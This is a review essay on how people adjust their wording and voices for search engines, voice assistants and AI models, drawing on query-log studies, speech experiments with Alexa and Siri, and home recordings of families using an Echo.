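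Doing what a system rewards can also serve the user's own ends. Velkova and Kaun describe a campaign by Johanna Burai, a Swedish design student frustrated that Google's image search for hands showed mostly white ones. In 2015 she put photographs of non-white hands on a website and persuaded newspapers and online outlets to write about it, and her pictures rose to the top results. She changed what Google showed by working entirely within its ranking rules. Unlike Burai, the woman with the lamp is not a publisher, and her goal is humbler, but she too gets what she wants by conforming.

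This disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. People choose from options that somebody else has set, and how freely they choose depends on how hard it is to refuse. Most people at home can refuse by walking to the switch instead, but refusing is much harder for someone who cannot easily make that walk.

The theorists disagree more stubbornly about whether the woman has lost something by adjusting. Collins argues that machines cannot fit a request to a person and a situation, and in later work he worried that people would stop noticing what machines lack and start deferring to them. Jones found that his students enjoyed working algorithms out, and he wants teachers to build on that enjoyment. Habscheid and colleagues also admire how flexibly competent speakers adapt their talk to a device. Joanne's family both gained and lost something, since they had become good at asking for light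 but had forgotten where the switch was. More data on how people phrase their requests will not settle whether the gain is worth the loss. Evidence that the woman had also stopped saying "please" to her family would be more relevant.

### Four explanations at four speeds

These writers' explanations are often compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. Designers set the speaker's grammar long before anyone buys it. A failed request and a second attempt take a few seconds. A folk theory might form over a dozen attempts, and a household routine over several months. The woman could have run into one of the designers' limits, reworded her request to get round it, concluded that the speaker has trouble with long sentences, and then kept the short form out of habit.

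The explanations suggest different outcomes if the company then updates the speaker to understand almost any phrasing, though these predictions are inferred from the accounts rather than stated in them. If the grammar was responsible, that pressure is gone and her wording should gradually loosen. If she was covering for failures, she no longer needs to, but she will discover this only if she happens to try a longer request. If she was acting on a theory, nothing will change until she hears about the update or finds a reason to doubt the theory. If "kitchen light on" has become part of how the household runs, she may keep saying it for years because it suits the household and nobody there sees a problem. Comparing requests recorded before and after an update would distinguish these explanations better than another round of interviews.

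All four might miss a more ordinary explanation, which is that people also speak to each other in bare nouns and imperatives when they are busy with a practical task. Habscheid and colleagues point to studies of such talk, including some on surgeons directing their assistants and on driving lessons. The woman might say "Kitchen light on" to anyone standing next to the switch while she had a hot pan in her hands.

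## How did people learn to phrase searches?

People were typing bare nouns into search boxes long before anyone owned a smart speaker. Pang and Kumar (2011), in *Search in the Lost Sense of "Query"*, contrast "how many calories in a banana" with "banana calories", and suggest that people may have learned the second form from search engines. Short queries brought back more results, and the content words determined which pages counted as relevant. This explanation is hard to confirm because most studies of search logs record what a crowd typed over some months and don't follow the same people over the years.

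### Why common words counted for little

A keyword search engine's index works much like the one at the back of a book. If the engine requires every word of the query to appear on a page, each extra word can only shorten the list of results. A query that includes "my", for example, excludes any page without that word, even one that answers the question.

Most engines score pages instead, and give rare words more weight. The computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones proposed the idea in 1972. In a common version, the weight of a word is

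log10(N/n)

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. The weight rises by one each time a word becomes ten times rarer. With a million documents and some invented counts, it works out like this:

| Word | Documents containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| the | 900,000 | 0.05 |
| headache | 10,000 | 2 |
| migraine | 1,000 | 3 |

In the simplest scheme, a page's score is the sum of the weights of the query words it contains. Suppose someone types "what is the best thing for a migraine", and that "what", "is", "for" and "a" are as common as "the". A page with all five of those words but not "migraine" gets 0.25 points for them, while a page with only "migraine" gets 3. Real engines also use how often a word appears on the page and which pages link to it, but the searcher still loses very little by typing just "migraine" and a word or two more. Many systems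 ignored words like "the" altogether.

People could notice this without knowing the formula. Someone who tried the whole sentence and then just two words would often have seen similar results, and the two words were quicker to type.

### The vocabulary problem

This weighting makes a search depend heavily on one or two words, which must also appear on the page. A page that contains "cephalalgia" but not "headache" scores zero for "headache".

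In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas and colleagues (1987) collected the terms that people spontaneously chose for things in five areas of computer use. The probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.2 in every area. The blogger Patrick Durusau quotes a similar figure from the group's 1983 paper, in which random pairs of people used the same word for an object only 10 to 20% of the time. So if one person names a command and another has to guess the name, the first guess will fail at least eight times in ten.

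Choosing a better name has limited benefit, because no single word accounts for more than a small share of people's attempts. Furnas and colleagues recommended that systems accept many words for the same thing, and reported that long lists of these aliases raised success rates three- to fivefold. From a starting rate of 15%, that would mean 45% to 75%.

A web searcher has an easier task than someone guessing a command, because thousands of authors have written about a topic such as headaches and the searcher needs only one good page. The choice of words still matters. *Where Do Queries Come From?*, by Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues, cites research showing that different queries for the same information bring different results. If the engine doesn't also search for synonyms, the searcher has to try them.

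### The grammar of a query

By August 2006, people's Yahoo searches consisted mostly of nouns. For *The Linguistic Structure of English Web-Search Queries*, Barr, Jones and Regelson (2008) had people label the part of speech of every word in 3,283 queries from that month's logs. Proper nouns such as "texas" made up 40.2% of the words and other nouns 30.9%. Verbs made up 2.4%, and determiners such as "the" and "a" 0.7%.

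The researchers then sorted 222 of the queries by form. About 70% were noun phrases, such as "free mp3s", while only 19 queries were what they called word salad, such as "mp3s free", and one was a question. People seem to have shortened their ordinary language rather than learned a new one. They dropped the small words but mostly kept English word order, even though a simple keyword engine would have treated "free mp3s" and "mp3s free" alike.

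Barr and colleagues also counted how often people changed each type of word from one query to the next. Numbers changed 49% of the time, adjectives 46% and prepositions only 8%. A typical number change was from "harry potter 6" to "harry potter 7". Much of this rewording probably came from people looking for something slightly different, rather than trying to fix the original query.

The 2006 figures cannot show how these habits arose because they don't include what the same people typed when they were new to searching. Many queries also had no longer version to shorten. Someone who types "ebay" to get to eBay is naming a destination, as a passenger might to a taxi driver.

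### Questions typed as keywords

A better place to look for adjustment is among people who had a question in mind. White, Richardson and Yih (2015), in *Questions vs. Queries in Informational Search Tasks*, studied the American logs of a commercial search engine from November 2011 to January 2013. Only 3.2% of queries took the form of a question. But when hired judges looked at 1,000 search sessions, including the later queries and the clicks, they decided that 10.3% of the people had been trying to find out something specific. About 70% of such requests therefore reached the engine as keywords. (More than half of the sessions began with someone trying to reach a particular site.)

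The researchers also tested whether keywords worked better than questions. They wrote descriptions of 103 search tasks, such as finding out what a term in linear algebra means, and asked workers to write either keywords or a question for each. They ran these queries through two commercial search engines, and other workers rated the top three pages without seeing the query. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, keywords scored 0.471 on one engine and 0.493 on the other, while questions written with a search engine in mind scored 0.465 and 0.487. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

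By the early 2010s, keyword queries worked no better than questions on average, at least when someone had already described the task in clear sentences. In the logs, keyword queries from people with a question in mind averaged 3.8 words, about half the 7.4-word average for full questions. This suggests that people used keywords more to save typing than because the engine required them. They may have started using keywords to suit the engine and continued because it was convenient, but these data cannot separate the two motives.

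### Did practice make queries shorter?

Pang and Kumar found that questions became more common in Yahoo's search logs from December 2009 to November 2010. They were testing whether people learn to shorten their queries as they get used to search engines, which should make questions rarer.

Their main difficulty was that people might ask more questions simply because they had started looking for different things, so they assumed that people who clicked on the same page wanted roughly the same information. They selected 423,672 pages that received at least 50 clicks in every month of the year and at least one click from a question. For each page, they calculated the share of each month's clicks that came from questions. The average share was about 4%. It showed a small but statistically significant rise of roughly 0.07 percentage points a month, or about 0.7 points from the first month to the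 last.

People moved towards phrasing searches as questions even though questions worked slightly worse. Those who asked them had to click further down the list to reach the same pages. The habit was not limited to beginners, since people who ran around 300 searches a month asked questions more often than light users did, although the rate fell again among the heaviest users.

I would give this study more weight than a simple count of questions because it holds the destination constant. But it doesn't follow individuals, so the rise could have come from newcomers who asked more questions, even if no earlier users changed their phrasing.

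One of the few records of searchers changing over time comes from a commercial job site, where Mao, Spina and colleagues studied registered users whose searches could go on for days or weeks. As time passed, the users applied more filters and their search terms became less varied. They may have learned which words the site handled well, or they may have worked out which jobs they wanted.

### What people did when a search failed

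Reformulation means rewording a query that gave unsatisfactory results. For *Frowns, Sighs, and Advanced Queries*, Aula, Khan and Guan (2010) of Google watched people do this in a laboratory, on tasks the researchers knew to be difficult. The first couple of searches looked much the same whether the task was easy or hard. On the hard tasks, people then sighed, bit their nails and stared at the results, and some began typing full questions.

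*How does search behavior change as search becomes more difficult?* (2010) reports on a laboratory study of 23 people and a larger online study, in which 179 participants completed an average of 22.3 tasks each. In the online study, people who were struggling more often phrased their queries as questions and used advanced search operators, and they spent more time on the results page. They also tended to write their longest query in the middle of the session. None of these signs reliably indicated difficulty by itself.

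By 2010, these searchers seem to have treated clipped wording as normal and tried a full question when it failed, which is almost the reverse of starting with ordinary speech and trimming it for the machine. The researchers were looking for signs of frustration, so their findings don't show whether the questions worked or whether anyone searched differently the next day.

### Speaking to the same search engine

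Yahoo's mobile app let people speak a query or type it. The app turned speech into text and then handled both kinds of query identically, so any difference in wording had to come from something other than how the engine matched words. Guy (2016), in *Searching by Talking*, compared 500,000 spoken queries with as many typed ones from April to October 2015. Spoken queries averaged 4.2 words and typed ones 3.2. The spoken ones also contained more of the small words that typists leave out, as a comparison with questions posted on the Yahoo Answers site makes clear:

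| Share of words | Typed queries | Spoken queries | Yahoo Answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 64.3% | 52.4% | 30.6% |
| Verbs | 8.7% | 12.1% | 21.6% |
| Determiners | 2.0% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Pronouns | 1.7% | 3.6% | 9.9% |

Some people said "please" in their spoken queries. When Guy compared spoken and typed queries of the same length, the spoken ones were still closer to ordinary language, but they were far from the questions that people write for each other.

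The effort of typing on a phone is an obvious explanation for part of the gap. Another is that people searched for different things by voice, with more queries about recipes and music videos and fewer about health. Guy did not compare the same person speaking and typing the same request. An earlier Google study had also found that spoken queries were shorter than typed ones, averaging 2.5 words against 2.9.

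### Ready-made wording and whole questions

Search engines also began to suggest wording. Google introduced autocomplete as an experiment in 2004 and made it standard on its home page in 2008. As a person types, it lists likely ways to finish the query, based largely on what other people have searched for. Someone who types "headache b" might see "headache behind eyes" and choose it. This eases the vocabulary problem, because recognising a suitable phrase is easier than thinking of one.

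Query suggestions also make the logs harder to interpret. Once people can pick a query from a list, the logs include words they might not have chosen themselves, and each pick can make the same suggestion more likely to appear for others. Suggestions might account for some of the rise in questions that Pang and Kumar found. In *Learning by Example*, Harvey, Hauff and Elsweiler (2015) explored using suggestions as examples from which people could learn to write better queries.

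In September 2013, Google announced Hummingbird, a new version of its core search algorithm that gave more weight to the meaning of the whole query. The search journalist Danny Sullivan gave the example of someone asking for the closest place to buy an iPhone 5s. An older engine might look for pages containing "buy" and "iPhone 5s", whereas Hummingbird could interpret "place" as a request for a shop.

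The move towards questions began before Hummingbird, the Google update that improved its handling of them. White and colleagues found that questions made up 2.3% of queries between May 2010 and July 2011, and 3.2% in the period that ended in January 2013.

### Longer queries in AI search

AI Mode, which Google launched in the United States in May 2025, answers searches with a language model and lets people ask follow-up questions. In May 2026, Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* reported that the average AI Mode query was three times as long as a traditional search. The most common first words were "what", "how", "I", "is" and "can". Google says people no longer worry about the "right way" to word a question.

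Google has since stated the figure more loosely. On a podcast for advertisers in October 2026, Shivani Mohan, who leads its research on how people search, said that query length "has increased 3x". Rijo (2026), in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*, points out that she gave no market, period or baseline. "Increased" suggests that people's searches have grown longer over time, but the May figure compares two services, so it doesn't show such a change.

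The ratio of AI Mode query length to traditional query length has also barely moved. Google said that early testers of AI Mode wrote queries two to three times as long as traditional ones. On its *Q4 earnings call*, Google put the figure at three times for the end of 2025, and Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai gave about the same figure in October 2026. Meanwhile, AI Mode had grown to more than a billion monthly users. The steady ratio fits better with people writing longer queries as soon as they open AI Mode than with people gradually unlearning keywords, which might be expected to raise the ratio over time. However, the figures are rounded, and newcomers with short queries could be hiding a change among existing users.

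An average can also triple without the typical query changing. Suppose that traditional queries average four words. If 90 of every 100 AI Mode queries also have four words and the other ten have 84 each, the average is twelve. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but Mohan (2026) says in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* that both short and long queries are growing.

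Many of the long queries are requests that nobody would have made to a search engine in 2006. Google's list of popular topics starts with creative work, and its example is a request for five sarcastic but sweet sticky notes for a spouse. Over six months, planning queries grew 80% faster than AI Mode queries overall, and requests to create images more than tripled in the first months of 2026. These tasks have no earlier keyword version for comparison, and asking for a three-day itinerary takes more words than asking for the weather.

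The same person may also use both keywords and fuller descriptions. Google says that shoppers often begin with traditional Search and then click through to AI Mode for more detail, so someone might type "kitten heels" into Search and then describe a budget and an occasion to AI Mode. The fuller description could itself be an adjustment to the machine, like the prompts people write for chatbots.

New tasks and a new setting therefore probably explain most of the tripling. Some older users may well have changed their phrasing too, since Pang and Kumar found more questions leading to the same pages, but that effect was tiny. Questions in their data were about 3.6 words longer than other queries, so a rise of 0.7 percentage points in the share of questions would lengthen the average query by less than 0.03 words.

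Repeating their test on AI Mode would be difficult, because people who get an answer directly may never click on a page that shows what they wanted. Google could instead compare how people who were already searching before May 2025 worded recurring requests, such as those for recipes or opening hours, before and after they started using AI Mode. Its published figures do not include this comparison.

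## How do people change their words and voices for a voice assistant?

Short queries save less effort in speech than in typing, but regular users of early voice assistants still said they shortened their requests. Experiments have since found that people also change how they sound.

### Learning to say "weather"

For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 people between November 2014 and February 2015 who had regularly used a voice assistant for at least a month. Ten of them used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana. All 14 described using fewer words when they spoke to their assistants.

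These users changed their wording by dropping everything except keywords, using fewer words, avoiding colloquial or complicated ones, or choosing more specific terms. They also changed their voices by speaking more slowly, enunciating or changing their accents. In 2014, Alexis Lloyd had wondered whether people would end up with Google accents and Apple accents.

Users usually began with ordinary speech, then simplified the request until they got the answer they wanted. To find out about the weather, for example, they might first ask whether to take an umbrella. Rob, a data analyst, used simple words and an exaggeratedly clear voice, "rinse and repeat as necessary". In 2010, frustrated Google searchers did the opposite, switching from keywords to full questions. People seem to start with whatever is normal for the medium, conversation when they speak and keywords when they type, and try something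 else if it fails.

With experience, some users adapted how they used Siri. Viv, a researcher, just said "weather" because she believed that Siri looked for keywords and ignored the words around them. Graham, a consultant, tested which phrasings worked. He could ask in one fairly natural sentence for a reminder to call his mother when he reached his father's house, but only because he had already told Siri who his parents were.

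The setting mattered too. Allan, a PhD student, said he might ask Siri "can you tell me what the weather's like today" in private, but in the street he would just say "directions from St Pancras to Waterloo station". The software was the same in both places, so recognition alone cannot explain the difference. He may have been embarrassed or in a hurry. The two requests are also hard to compare because he was asking for different things.

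The interviews are good evidence that people used these tactics and were aware of doing so, but much weaker evidence of how often they did. Twelve of the 14 interviewees were British, nine were men, and all had volunteered as regular users, so the sample left out anyone who had given up early. Luger and Sellen also relied on what people remembered saying, whereas the recordings of families at home covered in the next section show what people said. Someone who remembers speaking slowly to Siri may not have slowed down much, and may not know whether they would have done the same for a person who misheard them.

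### The same script for Alexa and a person

Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, compared how people spoke to a human experimenter and to an Amazon Echo during the same task. The participants were 68 adults, with an average age of about 20, and 49 children aged 7 to 12. All were native English speakers from California and took part over Zoom.

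In each round, the partner asked for a word and the participant read out a sentence such as "The word is pig." The partner reported what it had heard and asked for the sentence again. It got 20 of the 24 words right. For the other four, it said it had misunderstood and offered two possibilities, such as "pick or pig". The experimenter followed a script that matched Alexa's, including the number and type of errors.

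The Echo played preset lines, with five-second pauses for the participant to speak, and made mistakes where the researchers had placed them. Because it wasn't recognising speech, careful pronunciation could not reduce the errors, and participants could not learn during the session that it helped.

The final data contained 10,867 utterances. On average, people took longer over a sentence and raised their pitch when they spoke to Alexa. The paper reports these differences as coefficients from a statistical model, which take some converting. For the logarithm of duration, the coefficient for Alexa is 0.05. On the usual coding for this kind of model, that is the distance from the midpoint between the two partners, so the full gap is twice as large:

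e^(2 × 0.05) ≈ 1.105

People therefore took about 10% longer when speaking to Alexa, or an extra 0.15 seconds on a sentence of about 1.5 seconds. The figures for each age group are approximate and use the same conversion. Pitch is in semitones, the step between neighbouring keys on a piano.

| Speech to Alexa compared with speech to a person | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Extra duration | 13% | 8% |
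| Higher pitch, overall | less than 0.1 semitones | 0.26 semitones |
| Higher pitch, when correcting an error | less than 0.1 semitones | 0.36 semitones |

Adults mainly spoke more slowly, while children slowed down less and raised their pitch more. The children raised it further after Alexa misheard them. These changes are small. For a child with an average pitch of 250 hertz, a quarter of a semitone is less than 4 hertz, which most listeners would probably not notice in conversation. The slower speech would be easier to hear.

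The experiment could not measure loudness, because Zoom evened out the volume. It also gave participants a sentence to read, so they could not reword it as Luger and Sellen's users did. Other research that Cohn and colleagues review suggests that age also affects whether people reword a request or change how they say it. Children aged 9 to 12 tended to speak louder and exaggerate their speech when a computer character in a Swedish museum misunderstood them, whereas adults tended to rephrase. In a game with Alexa, most children aged 3 to 5 spoke louder after an error, and about a third tried other words or another pronunciation.

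### Social rules or a separate script?

Cohn and colleagues designed the experiment to test two theories of how people treat machines.

Media equivalence theory, which Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves developed in the 1990s, holds that people automatically apply human social rules to a machine that shows some sign of humanity, such as using language. In one experiment behind the theory, people rated a computer more favourably when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked, much as they might soften a criticism to someone's face. If the theory extends to speech, people should talk the same way to Alexa and to an experimenter when both behave alike.

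According to routinised interaction theory, people develop a separate script for machines, based partly on experience with them and partly on expectations. Someone who has learned that assistants mishear might speak carefully to a new one before it has made a mistake.

The overall differences in duration and pitch fit the second theory better, and what people did after Alexa heard them correctly is stronger evidence for it. Speakers normally say something more quickly the second time, since a listener who has already understood it needs less help. The model's estimates imply that participants shortened the repeated sentence by roughly 3% after the experimenter had heard it correctly, but barely shortened it for Alexa. Both partners had just shown that they understood, so people applying the same rule to both should have shortened the sentence by similar amounts. They seem to have kept speaking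 carefully to Alexa because of what they already believed about assistants.

This result counts against a simple version of media equivalence, but it doesn't show that people use the script only with machines. People also speak more carefully to infants and non-native speakers, and adults talking to infants keep their pitch high even when they repeat a word. The participants may have been treating Alexa as they would any listener they expected to struggle. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed a third partner, such as a person who seemed to have trouble hearing.

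Cohn and colleagues suggest that the children's higher pitch came from experience of being misunderstood, because speech recognition makes more mistakes with children. In one study they cite, a voice assistant responded correctly to only half the queries from children aged 5 to 10. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how often their participants had been misunderstood, and two other findings complicate it. German children aged 5 and 6 raised their pitch more for an apparent human than for a voice assistant. In *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024), people asked to imagine talking to an assistant slowed down regardless of how often they reported recognition errors.

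Thinking of Alexa as a person did not explain the main results either. About half of the adults and half of the children said Alexa seemed at least somewhat like a real person, and they lengthened their sentences and raised their pitch overall much as the others did. However, a follow-up analysis found that when Alexa heard them correctly, they shortened the repeated sentence more than the others did, as they would for a person. The researchers speculate that social rules may have more influence when a conversation goes smoothly.

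### When the listener mishears half the time

In an earlier experiment, Cohn and Zellou's *Prosodic differences in human- and Alexa-directed speech, but similar local intelligibility adjustments* (2021), Alexa misheard half of the sentences, compared with one in six in the later study. The human partner also misheard half. The 53 adult participants sat in a soundproof booth and listened to recordings of both partners while looking at a stock photograph of a woman or an Echo.

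They again spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa, but the differences were tiny, at most about 0.06 syllables a second and 0.06 semitones. For a sentence like "The word is boot", which takes about a second and a half, that is roughly a 2% change in speed. The adults in the 2024 study slowed down much more, perhaps because they were talking to a real device and a live experimenter, who may have seemed a far better listener than a recorded voice that was wrong half the time. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

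After an error, people changed their speech in much the same way for both partners. They spoke louder, more slowly and at a higher pitch, and they tailored some of the changes to the particular mistake. For example, if the partner was unsure whether it had heard "boot" or "beat", they pronounced the vowel of "boot" further back in the mouth, which made it less like the vowel of "beat".

The 2021 results partly support both theories. People spoke to Alexa differently from the start, as the separate-script theory predicts, but they repaired its errors as they repaired a person's. The 2024 study found a difference in repairs too, mostly among children. Cohn and Zellou suggest that the high error rate in the 2021 study may have hidden such a difference, because someone who speaks as clearly as possible and is still misunderstood half the time has little left to try with either partner.

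Alexa's recorded voice was lower than the woman's, so the participants weren't simply copying it. But *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) reviews studies in other settings where people did shift their pitch, loudness or speed towards those of animated characters, robots and virtual tutors.

Findings on pitch are less consistent than findings on speed. Studies with assistants, robots and computer characters in several languages have repeatedly found slower speech. But speakers varied their pitch more for Alexa in the 2021 experiment, and less for Siri in Cohn, Segedin and Zellou's *Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech* (2022).

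### Does slower speech help?

For *Factors modulating perception and production of speech by AI tools* (2025), Song, Rojas and Pycha had 21 Americans ask Alexa to spell words at a normal speed (about 4.4 syllables a second) and a fast one (about 6.5). The participants spoke to a real assistant, so the results show whether speed affects how well it recognises speech.

Fast speech hardly reduced Alexa's accuracy on common words with few sound-alikes, such as "check". It recognised 89.7% of them at normal speed and 89.1% at the fast speed. For rare words with many sound-alikes, such as "hag", accuracy fell from 77.5% to 59.8%. Human listeners' accuracy on similar words in an earlier study fell only from 90.0% to 85.0%. Song and colleagues suspect that the lack of context lowered Alexa's accuracy, since "I want you to spell" gives no clue to the word that follows. Alexa did recognise "dune",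 which is rare in everyday English, 97.6% of the time, perhaps because of the film.

This shows that rushing can hurt recognition, especially of an unusual name or title. Nobody in the experiment spoke more slowly than normal, so it doesn't show whether that helps. Earlier research found more recognition errors in both very fast and very slow speech. Cohn and Zellou also cite work in which speaking carefully to computers made recognition worse, which led to more misunderstanding and presumably to even more careful speech.

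Alexa also did not consistently improve as it heard more of the same voice during a session. Human listeners get used to an unfamiliar speaker and so take on some of the work of adapting as a conversation goes on, but in this experiment that work was left to the speaker.

Software can also use careful speech to detect when someone is addressing a device. *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, described earlier, treats louder, slower and higher-pitched speech as evidence that a person is talking to the machine. This could make it less likely to respond to people who talk to a device exactly as they talk to their family, although its developers don't report testing that.

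### Borrowing the computer's words

People also adjust by reusing words the machine has just used. If an assistant calls something a "playlist", a user who would normally say "mix" may start saying "playlist" too. People do this with each other, and researchers call it alignment.

In a 2011 paper, the psychologist Holly Branigan and her colleagues reported on games in which participants took turns with a partner to name and identify pictures. People reused their partner's words more when they believed the partner was a computer. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026), a review of how people adapt to those they talk to, describes an earlier experiment by members of Branigan's group. Participants reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system than when it presented it as an advanced one. They seem to have judged that a basic system was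 more likely to understand words it had already used, which may also explain the 2011 result.

People formed a belief about the program from the start-up screen before they used it, so this result is better evidence for the effect of expectations than a comparison between Alexa and a live experimenter, who differ in many ways. It also fits the folk theories described earlier. But people don't always align more with computers than with other people. Wu and Cai contrast the 2011 result with a 2025 experiment by Dunn and Cai, which found no difference in alignment between human and computer partners.

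Wu and Cai propose that speakers weigh how likely a particular listener is to understand their wording against the effort of saying it. This could lead people to speak differently to a person and a machine. Suppose that a friend understands a casual request 98% of the time and a careful one 99%. Speaking carefully gains one percentage point, which is hardly worth the effort. If an assistant understands the casual version 80% of the time and the careful one 95%, the gain is 15 points, which could justify the effort.

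On this account, speakers apply the same rule to everyone, based on their estimate of each listener's ability. That would explain why people also reuse the words of children and non-native speakers more than those of native-speaking adults. It also narrows the disagreement between the two theories, because what looks like a special script for machines could be an ordinary social skill applied to a listener assumed to be less able. The theories still make different predictions if an assistant improves. Speakers who keep updating their estimate should speak less carefully after enough successes, whereas those who follow a fixed script may not change.

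Wu and Cai also distinguish between doubts people might have about how reliably a listener can get from words to their meaning and doubts about how much it knows. The distinction could help explain why users try such different tactics, since clearer pronunciation addresses only the first kind of doubt.

### "1 grades" and other habits

In some studies, people treat machines socially, while in others they speak in curt keywords. To explain the difference, the linguist Netaya Lotze argues in *Human-Machine Interaction as a Complex Socio-Linguistic Practice* that each group of studies describes part of what people do, and that the same person can do both within one conversation.

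People have long simplified their language for computers. In a German experiment that Jürgen Krause and Ludwig Hitzenberger published in 1992, a user asked a database of school records how many pupils were repeating "1 Klasse" (1 grade), and the system could not process the question. A question about "2 Klassen" (2 grades) worked, so the user concluded that the system needed the plural and repeated the first question with "1 Klassen" (1 grades). The system answered, although the phrase is ungrammatical in German.

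Lotze sorts such behaviour into three kinds:

- Alignment is mostly automatic. People repeat a word or a sentence structure because they have just heard or read it.
- Acceptance means letting the system lead. In one exchange, a museum guide program offered to explain an exhibition that the visitor hadn't asked about, and the visitor said "ok".
- Simplification covers isolated keywords, bare commands and similar shortcuts, which people often choose deliberately.

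Lotze argues that people are more likely to behave as they would with a person while a conversation runs smoothly and the machine seems human. An error, she says, makes them think about what they are talking to, and they become more strategic. Some of her examples, from an unpublished experiment on Alexa by her colleague Greilich, fit this pattern. One participant, on a first attempt, asked Alexa to "please" find out Leonardo DiCaprio's age. Another said only "Thomas Mann Nobelpreis" (Thomas Mann Nobel Prize) on a third attempt at one request, and "5 Tickets Gemäldegalerie Alte Meister" (5 tickets Old Masters Picture Gallery) on a sixth attempt at another. These were all different requests and Lotze gives no totals, but the examples match what Luger and Sellen's users said they did.

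The Alexa in that experiment was built for spoken commands, so a short sentence with a verb should have suited it better than a string of noun keywords. Lotze thinks people were treating Alexa like Google search. She argues that people's ideas about a technology change more slowly than the technology, and that people often bring habits from an older system to a newer one. If so, some of their adjustments suit the older system rather than the one they are using.

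Her own figures don't fully agree with Branigan's. In logs of typed conversations with customer-service chatbots from 2000 to 2016, users repeated the program's words and sentence structures about half as often as people repeated each other's in comparable help-desk chats. The difference may come from the tasks. A naming game offers a few competing words for each picture, and choosing the partner's word is an obvious way to be understood. The chatbots often wrote like brochures, a style few customers would have wanted to imitate. Lotze also points out that a repeated word can have several causes. A user may have picked it up without noticing or chosen it because it was probably in the system's database, and the log would look the same either way.

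Laboratory studies may make people's speech to machines look more polite than it is at home. The chatbot logs show 1.5 to 6 instances per conversation of behavior that would be rare between people, such as swearing at the program or breaking off abruptly. No participants swore at Alexa in Greilich's experiment, probably because they knew that researchers were listening.

Lotze's framework accounts for most of the conflicting findings, but partly because it can explain almost any result afterwards. It allows for how human the machine seems, how conscious users are of their own choices, and wider changes in language. The claim that errors push people from social habits towards deliberate strategies is easier to test, and the evidence is mixed. The claim fits the users who moved from full sentences to keywords, but less so Cohn and Zellou's participants, who responded to a machine's errors with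 the same vocal changes they used for a person's. Rewording may be more deliberate than raising one's voice, in which case both results could be right.

### Longer turns with a newer assistant

Most of this evidence comes from assistants that matched requests to a fixed set of commands, or from scripts that imitated them. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026) studied people talking to gpt-realtime, an OpenAI model that takes in speech and replies in speech. Between October and December 2025, 78 university students learning German each played a spot-the-difference game in German twice, once with a classmate and once with the model. They played by describing rooms in a haunted house.

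The students took longer turns with the model than with a classmate, averaging 18.0 words rather than 12.1, and paused less within them. However, they took fewer turns with the model and had a smaller share of the talking time. Conversations between classmates were quicker and full of short contributions, while those with the model were closer to a series of monologues.

The students' longer turns may still have been an adjustment to the model. It took up more of the conversation than a classmate did, even though the researchers had told it to keep to one or two sentences. It was also slower to join the quick back-and-forth people use to check that they understand each other. Without a nod or a quick "ja" to rely on, students had reason to say more in each turn.

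The students were also more likely to reuse the model's grammatical patterns than their classmates', even after the researchers accounted for how much more the model said. This is alignment again, but language learners have a special reason to copy a fluent partner rather than a classmate at their own level. Native speakers asking a voice assistant to turn on a light or find a recipe may not do the same.

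The results also do not show whether the students spoke more slowly or clearly to the model than to a classmate, because the researchers worked from transcripts and did not analyse pitch or articulation. *Interacting with Alexa*, the nine-month study of an adult with Down syndrome, did examine recordings. It found stable routines, with slightly faster speech in longer commands, but one person's speech cannot show what most users do.

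A better test would repeat Cohn and colleagues' matched scripts with a model like gpt-realtime and follow the same people for several months. It would show whether their sentences to the machine stay 10% longer when the machine rarely mishears them.

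## How do households rearrange talk and routines around a smart speaker?

In most experiments on speech to machines, one person talks to one device. At home, several people may be within earshot, and a request to the smart speaker has to fit in with whatever else they are doing. Household members adjust when they speak, who speaks and where they put the device, as well as the words they use.

For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues gave five households an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs Alexa, for a month each. Three households were couples and two were families with two children. A recorder beside the Echo saved only the minute before and the minute after it detected the word "Alexa", so the researchers could hear what led up to a request and how people reacted. They collected over six hours of recordings containing 883 requests, or about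 six per household per day. Many belonged to one of 185 longer sequences, in which people tried again or asked for something related.

### A game on Mother's Day

A family the researchers call the Kents had been using their Echo for about a week when they sat down to dinner on Mother's Day. Susan, the mother, said that "in a minute" she would like to play Beat the Intro, a game in which Alexa plays the first few seconds of a song and players guess the title and artist. Her son Liam groaned. Susan said "Alexa", waited about a second and named the game. Her husband Carl reminded Liam what day it was, and both parents told him to keep eating. Then Susan called Alexa twice and asked it to play the game.

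When that failed too, Carl tried saying only the wake word and the name of the game. "It does it for you," said Susan, but five seconds of silence followed. Their daughter Emma said that Alexa didn't like that. She made the request again with the word "play" in it, and while she paused after the wake word, Carl wondered aloud whether they had the right name. Two seconds later, Alexa asked whether she wanted to hear a station for "b b intro".

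Emma said no. Carl protested that they had played the game the other night. Susan tried "Alexa, skills, beat the intro" ("skills" is Amazon's term for add-on programs) and got another four and a half seconds of silence. She said the wake word again, much louder. The family eventually got to play, though the paper doesn't quote the request that worked.

They each seem to have had a different idea of what was wrong. Carl suspected the name, Emma apparently thought the request needed a verb, and Susan tried telling Alexa what kind of thing she wanted. Alexa's question about "b b intro" was the only helpful reply. It showed that the software had misheard the name, and the offer of a station suggests that it had taken "play" as a request for music.

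Later that evening, Susan asked Alexa to "set us a family quiz". Alexa replied that it couldn't find the answer to the question it had heard, which gave them fewer clues than before about what to change. Emma and Liam repeated the request almost word for word, with Liam adding "please". Both kept the word "set", which was probably what Alexa could not match to a command. Carl said "enable family quiz" instead, and Alexa offered a quiz with a similar name.

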